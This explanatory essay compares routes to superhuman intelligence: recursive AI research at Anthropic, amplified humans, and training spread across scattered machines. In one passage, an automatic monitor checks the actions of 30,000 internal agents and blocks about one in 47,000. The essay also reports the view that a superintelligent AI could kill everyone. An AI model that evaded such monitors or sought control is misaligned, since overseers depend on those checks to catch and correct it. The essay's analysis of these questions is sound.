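The modern form of Good's argument requires only that AI systems speed up AI research, even if they aren't better than people at everything. The resulting systems could then speed it up further. AI systems might do this by improving code and chip designs, or by producing training data, such as worked solutions that companies use to train the next model. This gives the data centre another advantage, because the experiments and training need a large stock of chips and would be hard to run across a billion networked objects such as brakes and rice cookers.

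Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject. The company gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

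In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers could measure how much of the gap an answer closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, working a total of 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

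Choosing the problem is still the models' main weakness. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. Since the company picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. Anthropic argues that Claude may not need better judgement, because most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

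By September 2026, Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did at least large parts of the work in more than 90 per cent of cases, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic built the measure from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledged that its own models did the rating.

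The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds the work up. If an engineer spends half her time writing code and an AI takes over all of it, she can finish at most twice as much, however quickly the AI writes, because the rest of her job takes as long as before. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's engineers were each adding more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Nobody claims that AI progress was 45 times as fast. One reason for the gap, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, is that Anthropic's agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

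Staff estimates of the speed-up are not much better. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, and the company suspected that this was too high. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. The report's survey had a small sample and badly framed questions, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers of this kind. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially long before AI fully automated it.

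In August, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, but said it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR then made its own estimate, with access to the company's staff, computing figures and unreleased models from August 12 to October 29. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and said that growth in computing power did not explain it. AI alone would then have raised the speed to roughly 1.7 times the old one, which fits what Anthropic said in August. In informal polls, some employees had put their own speed-up as high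 as 12 times.

This is probably the best evidence so far that the feedback has begun, but outsiders can't check much of it. Diario Popular notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. The index of progress covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period. Overall, METR allowed for a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

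Even a well-established doubling would not settle the main part of Good's argument. A company that gets much better tools could work twice as fast from then on and never speed up again. The feedback compounds only if each generation of models adds a further speed-up and the gain exceeds the growing difficulty of the research. One year of acceleration is consistent with either a one-time speed-up or compounding. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast automated AI research and that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

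Genewein and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good tests might stop the process early. An AI can try thousands of changes to a program overnight if it only has to measure running time. It is much harder to tell automatically whether a change has made a model wiser or better at choosing research problems, and a system that used a bad test to choose its changes could make itself worse. Larger experiments also take time, and an AI that thinks faster would still have to wait for chip factories to be built. Even if the feedback is real, it could therefore take years to produce anything like Good's machine.

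### One building, many agents

By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This raises an objection to the whole route. A data centre that holds thousands of agents, each with its own task, seems to contain a society, and Amodei himself compares it to a country. That makes it much less distinct from a network of many small thinkers.

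In 1962, Good expected machines to communicate with one another so that they could act as a single machine, which human committees can't do because speech is too slow. If the communication were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to connect themselves into one. His cheap robots would have bodies out in the world, but their "brains" would probably be in the main machines.

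Genewein and colleagues note that a human chief executive can't talk to every employee, so large companies need layers of managers, who pass on only part of what they hear. An AI in the same position might talk to everyone in its organisation, and could plan for them all with far fewer layers. Genewein and colleagues don't predict whether this kind of central planning will win out over markets of agents.

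People who favour the data-centre route can accept all this, because by "centralised" they mean that the chips are in a few places and one company controls what runs on them, however many thinkers there are. Anthropic says that an automatic monitor checks every action of its 30,000 agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A society of river gauges owned by farmers, towns and power companies would have no obvious place for such a monitor.

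Good's argument is simplest for a single machine that is better than people at everything. A country of geniuses also has to divide its work, settle disagreements and notice when many copies are making the same mistake, so it might be less capable than the talent of its members suggests. The route also stays centralised only while the same few companies remain in control. If they rented out the chips to thousands of separate customers, no one would direct the work as a whole.

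## The case for amplified humans

The amplified-human route starts with a mind that is already generally intelligent. An unaided person can notice that felled trees are causing floods, or choose a sensible research problem. The superhuman thinker would be that person, or a group of people, with extra parts. Vinge argued in 1993 that this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, and he thought it ought to be easier to build on that than to work out what humans are and then build machines with all the same qualities.

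The second half of the comparison is less convincing now, since AI companies have trained fairly general models without first working out what humans are. But people are still a working example of general intelligence, and engineers have wanted to build on human intelligence since the early days of computing.

### Licklider's partner and Engelbart's clerk

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider became one of the main early promoters of interactive computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon work together so closely that the partnership would think as no human brain ever had. He took the word *symbiosis* from biology, where it describes pairs such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He contrasted this partnership with two other arrangements. A "mechanically extended man" directs everything,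 and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. In a "humanly extended machine", engineers have tried to automate the whole job, and people do only what proved infeasible to automate.

Licklider's evidence was a diary of his own working hours from the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to put six experiments on speech into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. If a machine had done all of this preparation instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much actual thinking in a day. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample.

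In the partnership Licklider imagined, the computer would find information, turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and plot the results. The person would form the hypotheses, ask the questions, judge the answers and deal with improbable situations that no program covered. People would also set the goals, "at least in the early years". Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then he expected perhaps 15 years of symbiosis, though he said the number "may be 10 or 500", and he thought this period should be the most intellectually creative in history.

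Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set no such end date. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an architect working at a screen three feet across, with a computer as his "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation in a hillside and specifies floors and walls, and the computer redraws the scene. When he asks about glare, it calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It can also simulate each future occupant's day to show where people will get in one another's way. The architect supplies the ideas for the building and decides when it suits the site.

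Engelbart thought that educated people were already amplified. He described each as part of an H-LAM/T system, a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system and comes from organising ordinary abilities better, so nobody's native intelligence has to rise. To show how much a tool can matter, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and he asked how commerce, government or long arguments would have developed if people had never had anything better. One improvement could also lead to others. If people could copy and rearrange text easily, they could draft their thoughts in any order, then manage more complicated notes, and then attempt work that needed such notes.

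Engelbart assumed that when the system solves a hard problem, the key decision comes from the structure of ideas in the human's mind, and that everything the system has done up to then serves to develop that structure. So the architect in his example has to understand the building by the end. Licklider's division of labour could work with less understanding, provided that the person set good goals and could judge the results.

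### Tools, implants and biology

AI assistants now do the kind of clerical work that Licklider wanted computers to do. He thought that language might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis between people and computers, because people gave computers exact steps to follow but gave one another goals. Language models now accept goals in ordinary words. A user can ask why a town keeps flooding, and an assistant will divide the question into parts, look for data and draft an answer for the user to check. It will also suggest hypotheses, which Licklider had left to people. In 1993, Vinge wanted systems in which users guide the program as much as it informs them, and he suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

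A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. Electrodes record the activity of neurons, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements or words. A device can also stimulate neurons, and the brain learns what the new signals mean. Vinge thought slow links were feasible because people learn so flexibly that engineers might not have to choose the exact neurons. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to understand vision in fine detail and place a huge web of electrodes precisely.

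Even this would use a path the eyes already use. Adding a new high-bandwidth path is much harder. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was forming, starting with animals. The hope is that people could then use an outside memory or simulation as readily as their own memories. A faster connection alone would do less, because the user would still have to understand whatever arrived through it.

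Biological enhancement changes the brain itself. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, by the scientist and science fiction writer David Brin, lists many ways to raise human intelligence, from better nutrition and education to drugs, brain stimulation, genetic changes and longer lives that leave more time to learn. The genetic methods rely on the very many DNA variants that each slightly affect intelligence. A clinic can estimate the variants' combined effect in each of several embryos, and parents can choose among the embryos. Editing would change the variants directly, but in adults it would have to reach a very large number of brain cells.

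Of all these methods, biological enhancement would most clearly produce a superhuman *person*, because no machine does any of the thinking. People who want to edit genes presumably think that some problems need a better brain, however good the tools are. Engelbart, by contrast, doubted that native intelligence limited most people's effectiveness, and expected better tools and methods to bring gains comparable to those in travel since horses and sailing ships.

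### Networks of people and the global brain

The fourth way to amplify people is to connect them through computers, as in Vinge's Internet scenario. Suppose a doctor in Lima describes a rash she has never seen before. A search program finds a similar description by a vet in Kenya, who has seen it in goats, and a chemist who reads their exchange recognises the effects of a particular pesticide. By combining what they knew, the network let the three of them solve a problem that none could have solved alone.

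In his September 2005 talk, Vinge called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and said that technology could draw on it gradually. If so, this scenario doesn't require anything to wake up. But humanity can be very slow to produce that wisdom, and the doctor's question might as easily have gone unanswered.

The *global brain* is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, one of its main theorists, compares web pages to neurons and the links between them to synapses, the connections between neurons. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms that would let the web learn from its users. Roughly, a link would grow stronger as more people followed it, much as connections in a brain strengthen with use, and pages that people often visit one after the other would gain a direct link.

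Heylighen's later paper *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* also connects the global brain with *stigmergy*, in which individuals coordinate through the traces they leave in a shared environment. Ants do this with scent trails. Wikipedia editors do something similar when one person leaves an article half finished and a stranger completes it without anyone assigning the work.

*The Emerging Scholarly Brain* (Kurtz, 2010) traces the network back to learned communication, which let humans form large groups that could store information and divide up problems. Kurtz treats society as a super-organism, for which electronic communication and memory now form something like a brain. He thought it was at a very early stage, and suggested that people might now be building the future organism's "lizard brain".

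Critics worry that a global brain would reduce individual freedom and make people think alike. Its theorists reply that groups are intelligent only when their members are diverse and independent, a point they take from James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*. On this view, a good global brain would need such members, but an actual network wouldn't necessarily have them. A company that earns money by showing everyone the same popular things might well destroy the diversity the theory depends on.

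Unlike Digital Gaia, the global brain depends on people. In the 1990s, the web would have stopped producing new ideas if its users had left. That dependence is less clear now that AI models can write pages, search them and answer questions.

### What stays human when machines do the thinking

In his 2010 notes, Vinge paraphrases Brin's image of computers as a "neo-neocortex", a further layer of brain that could keep growing. The organic part would go on providing "desire, setting goals and aims", which humans have always been good at. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, handles much of language and planning, while older structures beneath it play a large part in hunger, fear and other drives.

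The mayor of the town in the river basin might be an amplified human. She wants the floods to stop, and her machine layer forecasts the river, discovers that landowners are felling trees in the hills, designs a new reservoir, and drafts a law and the letters to persuade people to accept it. She contributes only the goal and her signatures. She could be a superhuman planner, or an ordinary person with a very capable machine that plans for her.

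Brin's image supports the first description. The mayor's neocortex already does most of her planning, often to serve drives it did not originate, and she doesn't think of it as an intruder that has taken over. She also cannot explain how her brain recognises a face. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if the person relies on it as others rely on their brains. By that reasoning, a machine layer that is always with her and works for her ends could be part of her mind. Everything the system does would still start from something she wants, and a reservoir has value to the machine only because of what she wants.

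The main difficulty is that setting goals takes thought. "Stop the floods" doesn't specify whose valley the reservoir will fill, or how much the town should pay to save one farm. If the machine layer settles these questions, it is choosing most of the aims as well as the methods. The mayor could settle them herself, but she would need to understand the options, and she might ask the machine to explain them and then to recommend one. Her desires would still influence what the system did, but less and less.

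A neocortex also can't work without the rest of the person, while the machine layer might run just as well for another mayor or for nobody. If the machine layer passed the stricter test that Genewein and colleagues considered, in which adding people makes virtually no difference, the mayor would add almost nothing to its ability. Her position would be close to what Licklider called a humanly extended machine, except that she would be there to be served, not because engineers had failed to automate her job.

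Engelbart's standard seems the most useful here. By that standard, the system has amplified the mayor's intelligence if she comes to understand the choices well enough to reject a plan for good reasons. Brin's division of labour allows this, but it also allows the system to amplify only her power by giving her what she wants.

If amplification did improve her understanding, it would raise a different problem. In 1993, Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown very great could have with "the soul that it was originally". The later mind would contain everything the earlier one had been, and vastly more. People change a great deal between five and fifty without usually thinking that they have been replaced, so gradual growth may not be a loss. But people at fifty rarely have the aims they had as children, and a mayor who became a thousand times more capable could also lose her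 original aims.

### A few billion people

Vinge argued in 2010 that this route has a limit. However good the networks are, the human side consists of a few billion people, and the machine side has "a lot more headroom". Suppose people and machines each do half of the useful thinking in a combined system. If the machines' output then grows a hundredfold and the people's output stays the same, the human share falls to about 1 per cent. If every person also became ten times as productive, the human share would still be only about 9 per cent.

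Even a small human share of the thinking can be the part that matters, as the mayor's wish is, but it can also be the slowest part. Anthropic's agents already spend most of their session time waiting for a person to respond, and an organisation that removed the person would work faster. Amplified humans would therefore tend to hand over more decisions, even if they preferred to keep them.

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification and networks at least gave hope that something like humanity could guide further progress. He also suggested that machines might always depend partly on living things, and that later minds might want to keep ordinary humans as a backup in case of disaster. These last two suggestions are reasons people might survive alongside superhuman machines, which is a weaker claim than that the superhuman thinker would be a person.

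### Merging with AI, or enhancing people first

Advocates of merging accept that the machine side will grow faster and want people to grow with it. The best known is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has argued for combining human and artificial intelligence since the 1990s and continues to do so in *The Singularity is Nearer*. He has suggested that computers no bigger than a red blood cell could connect the neocortex with artificial intelligence outside the body. He thinks people would gain abilities gradually and remain human, much as in Brin's image.

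Elon Musk's reasons are more defensive. He expects AI to overtake people in most fields, and set up Neuralink to develop BCIs with much higher bandwidth than a keyboard or screen. He thinks an advanced BCI would keep human thinking relevant for longer, a modest aim that is close to Licklider's idea of an interim.

An essay in Discover gives a reason the merger might last. It compares people and computers to the right and left halves of a brain, with people reasoning creatively and computers doing fast, narrowly focused work. It proposes that the Singularity should be a gradual augmentation of the human mind. The argument depends on computers remaining poor at creative work, a much less safe assumption now than when the essay appeared.

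Others want enhanced humans before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that such an AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. He wants governments to halt its development, and has proposed using the time to make people smarter, in the hope that they could solve AI safety problems that researchers have so far been unable to solve. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who once worked at the same institute, promotes research on genetic methods for similar reasons.

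Advocates of a merger mostly want AI companies to keep making progress, because a merger requires capable AI. The second group needs the companies to stop until the amplified humans are ready. A child from an embryo chosen in 2026 would start a research career around 2050, so the halt would have to last for decades unless someone finds a method that works on adults.

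## Whether widely separated machines can think as one system

A human brain is about 15 centimetres long, a data centre can be several hundred metres long, and Digital Gaia would cover the Earth. The distance between a system's parts affects both latency, or delay, and bandwidth. Latency mainly affects how fast the system can think, and bandwidth mainly affects whether it can learn.

### Delay

A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre through optical fibre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. It therefore needs at least 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away, which is two million times as long as the 50 nanoseconds it needs to cross 10 metres of a data centre.

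Nerve fibres carry signals at about 0.5 to 100 metres per second, so a signal can take between 1.5 and 300 milliseconds to cross the brain. A delay of a tenth of a second across a planet-sized network is well within that range. If delays of this length don't stop a brain from working as one mind, they can't by themselves stop the network from doing so.

But such a network would lose much of the advantage of being electronic. If a chain of reasoning has a million successive steps, and each step involves a signal to the far side of the Earth, the delays add up to nearly 28 hours. If the signals only have to cross 10 metres, the delays add up to a twentieth of a second. So a planetary mind could think quickly within each region, but slowly about anything that involved all of them.

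Vinge's network would be much slower if its messages really passed from neighbour to neighbour, because each device would have to receive the message and send it on. The optical switches in Epoch AI's calculation do this in 28 microseconds, but a cheap battery-powered radio might need 10 milliseconds. If the radios were 100 metres apart, a message would need 200,000 hops to reach the far side of the Earth and would take over half an hour. That delay would be acceptable for the gauges in the river basin, since a flood takes hours to come down a valley, but it would be too long for a conversation.

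Delay is also a serious problem for language models. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the model can't start on the next token until it has finished the last. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each layer runs on a separate device, 20 milliseconds from the next. Each token then takes 1.6 seconds, not counting calculation time. A 400-token answer, about 300 words, would take nearly 11 minutes. With the same devices 10 metres apart, the delay would be 4 microseconds per token.

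Engineers can reduce this delay by using devices large enough to hold 20 layers each, so that a token needs only four hops and the delay falls to 80 milliseconds. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. A version for scattered machines makes them more than 2.5 times as fast, according to *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey. The 80-device case would still take about 0.6 seconds per token. Running many conversations at once keeps all the devices busy, but it doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

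So it makes little sense to spread one model across a continent if a single building can hold it. Complete models in different countries can still send one another finished text, which crosses an ocean with no noticeable delay, but they would be cooperating more like colleagues than like parts of a brain.

### What machines have to send during training

The simplest way to share training is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of a large batch of text. From this it calculates a local gradient, a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, that gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the model's predictions. The sites then synchronise by exchanging their gradients, averaging them, and applying the same average to every copy, so that all the copies are identical again before the next batch.

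The sites have to exchange a gradient after every batch, which is difficult because it has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) estimates how long this would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving one update would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take roughly 5,000 years. The largest model that these homes could synchronise in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's total.

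A small sensor would be far slower. At 5 kilobits per second, a plausible rate for a low-power, long-range radio, it would need about 44 days to send one 19.2-billion-bit update of the 600-million-parameter model, and another 44 days to receive the average at the same speed. A Berkeley mote sending one kilobit per second would need more than seven months to send the update.

### How to send less

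Researchers have found several ways to cut this traffic, and the most important is to synchronise less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, works roughly as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different text for many steps, sometimes as many as 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site compares its new parameters with the old ones to find how far training has moved them.
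4. The sites exchange these movements and average them.
5. They apply the average to the old shared model, along with some momentum from earlier rounds, and all start again from the result.

For example, if a parameter starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52, the average movement is 0.04, so the shared value becomes 0.54 before any momentum is applied. If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps instead of after every step, they send one five-hundredth as much data in total. Latency also stops mattering, because a delay of a tenth of a second is negligible when exchanges are half an hour or so apart.

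However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and an average of several different models usually performs slightly worse than one model trained on everything. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training computation. If each further eightfold increase in sites caused the same proportional loss, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one data centre to reach the same performance. This is only an extrapolation, because nobody has tested DiLoCo near that scale.

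Ordinary DiLoCo also sends all its data at once, which can leave the chips idle while they wait for a slow connection. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into groups, sends the groups at different times, and continues training during the transfers. It also uses fewer bits for each number in the updates. Together, these changes reduce the bandwidth required to about a hundredth of what ordinary data parallelism needs.

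Slow or broken machines remain a problem, because every site waits for the last one to report. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes a method that requires only approximate agreement between machines, so a late or failed message does less damage. This is closer to how the river gauges work, but the experiments only covered models with up to about a billion parameters.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, kept a central program that averages updates but did not make it wait for every group of chips. It collects updates from the groups that are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and leaves out any that have failed. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with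 58 per cent for a more conventional system that could also keep running without failed chips. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones.

This may seem to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from using eight sites. The newer method averages the updates differently, which may help. Test scores are also noisy, so they might not clearly show a difference of a third in training computation.

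The second way to reduce traffic is to compress each update, by using fewer bits per number or sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Covenant-72B*. They divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept the 64 largest in each. Each number kept needed 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. They also synchronised only once every 30 steps, so the total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

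Throwing away more than 98 per cent of the numbers would normally do a lot of damage. To limit the damage, each machine records what it left out and adds most of it to its next update. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction will eventually grow large enough to send, though the other machines will receive it late.

Data parallelism still requires every site to hold the whole model, even when the sites rarely synchronise. Pipeline splitting avoids this by giving each device only a few layers. Each device passes its results to the one holding the next layers and, during training, receives corrections back from it. The pipeline can process many pieces of text at once, each at a different point, so latency does less harm than when a user is waiting for an answer.

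The results can be large, however. In the model that Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained in *Agora* (2026), each boundary between devices must carry 5,120 numbers per token, or about 671 megabits for a passage of 4,096 tokens. A connection of 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds to send that.

In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) reduced this by up to 100 times with what their company, Pluralis Research, calls Protocol Models. These models restrict what each layer can contribute, so a device can send about 50 numbers per token and the next device can reconstruct all 5,120 from them. In their tests, models with billions of parameters learned as well over 80-megabit connections as over 100-gigabit data-centre links. But the restriction makes a model less flexible. The model in *Agora* has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted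 version of the same design would have about 12 billion.

Pipelines also become more practical as models grow, because the connections between devices limit a large model less than a small one. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between devices but quadruples the calculation each device does between messages.

### Models trained over the internet

Several groups have now used these methods to train real models, and the largest runs so far took place between 2024 and 2026.

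| Run | Parameters | Training | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved machines with 112 H100 chips | 32.7% on MMLU |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Further training of an existing model | More than 800 machines | Possibly worse than the original model |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all | 67.1% on MMLU |
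| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | About 60 outside machines at a time, 330 in all | Slightly behind a centralised run |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, with four options per question, so guessing gives about 25 per cent. INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, scored not far above that. Llama-2-7B, a smaller model that Meta trained conventionally on twice as much text, scored 41.7 per cent in the same comparison. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. The chips worked for about 38 minutes at a time, then waited about 8 minutes for the exchange.

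INTELLECT-2 distributed a different kind of work, reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Machines can make these attempts separately and need to send back only the text, so the work suits slow connections. The machines that made the attempts used about four times as much computing power as the ones that did the training. However, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They add that this may be due to general flaws in this type of training rather than to using scattered machines.

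Covenant-72B is the best evidence that model size is no longer the obstacle to training across widely separated machines. Its machines computed for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only about 70 seconds to exchange updates, although the model was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a validator program tested whether each contribution improved the model. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Llama-2-70B on MMLU (67.1 against 65.6 per cent) but lower on several tests of common-sense reasoning.

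This comparison favours Covenant-72B, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Lidin and colleagues had newer training data. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

The reported connection speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads also seem questionable. At the stated compression, one update of a 72-billion-parameter model is almost 16 gigabits, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. The machines may have had faster connections than reported. They were not home computers in any case, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

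Pluralis-8B came closer to using ordinary hardware. It ran for 40 days in May and June 2026, mostly on graphics cards that Nvidia sells to consumers and professionals. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63 per cent as much text as a centralised cluster of H100s would have.

Avraham and colleagues also made a fairer comparison than most. They trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster with the same data, restricted layers and averaging method, and the reference model's training error was only slightly lower. But they stopped the reference run less than halfway through. Because both models used compression, the comparison measures how much unreliable, scattered machines hurt training, but not how much compression does.

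Several machines in this run held copies of each group of layers, and the copies matched only loosely. Every 20 training steps the machines averaged 5 per cent of the parameters, so each parameter went about five and a half hours between averages. In that time the copies drifted slightly more than the shared model moved, and the researchers think more frequent averaging might have helped.

The run also depended heavily on Pluralis. The company supplied 44 machines, which handled the first and last groups of layers and some of the work in the middle, while outside participants supplied about 60. Pluralis also ran the service that controlled who could join and which layers they worked on.

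All of these models are small by current standards. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest internet training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest conventional ones. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies' models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts the trends will last that long. It questions whether the organisers can gather enough computing power, though it doesn't expect bandwidth to stop them.

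### Twenty-three sites on private fibre

A company that owns all of its sites can solve the bandwidth problem more simply, by building faster connections between them. Kryś and colleagues call training across such sites *distributed*, because one organisation coordinates it. They reserve *decentralised* for training where many contributors supply the computers and nobody is in charge. By that definition, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are only partly decentralised.

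Epoch AI designed a distributed training run that would use 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than any single site is likely to get soon. It found 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each one. A 4,800-kilometre ring of dedicated fibre would connect the data centres. In 100 days, the data centres could train a model with 72 trillion parameters, using about 100 times as much computation as the largest run at the time.

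The design uses ordinary data parallelism, with a full exchange after every batch and no techniques to reduce the traffic. Each batch would contain about 1.1 billion tokens, since larger ones would bring little further benefit. The run would need about 1.8 million batches, leaving a little under 5 seconds for each. Epoch AI wanted the exchanges to add no more than 5 per cent to the length of the run, so each had to take less than a quarter of a second.

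A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre, but bandwidth is a bigger obstacle than this latency. At 16 bits per parameter, every exchange involves sending about 1.15 petabits over each link. The links would have to carry 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable and 100 million times the upload speed of the typical home. At that rate, the data would take about 190 milliseconds to send, bringing the total to roughly 220 milliseconds, of which latency is only about a tenth.

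Neither money nor time is a serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million. The buildings would cost around $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion, so the network would cost less than half a per cent as much as the buildings alone. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take only about five days longer.

Nobody has built such a system, and the estimate leaves out several difficulties. A company would need permits in many states, each added link could fail, and a future training method might need more communication than the fibre could carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build sites as large as they can and link them only when they run out of local power.

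Companies have already started training models across separate sites on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Google DeepMind (2026) used its decoupled version of DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centres can often provide that much bandwidth. A company could therefore choose between paying for much faster links and accepting the drift that comes with DiLoCo.

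### Data centres, home computers and sensors

Linked data centres can train a model as one system, even across a continent, but it is less clear that they would think as one. After training, each of the 23 sites would have a complete copy of the model. A single site could then do the whole calculation, so there would be little reason to pass every token around a 4,800-kilometre ring. The sites would share what they learned, but each would probably answer its own questions.

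There is less evidence that home computers can take part than the phrase "consumer graphics cards" suggests. Pluralis-8B required 80 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The median outside machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal PC, so many were probably workstations or rented servers. Ordinary home computers could still help with reinforcement learning, or hold a few layers of a model if their connections were good enough. They could probably help train useful models this way, but so far none close to the best. A model spread across many homes would also be slow to answer.

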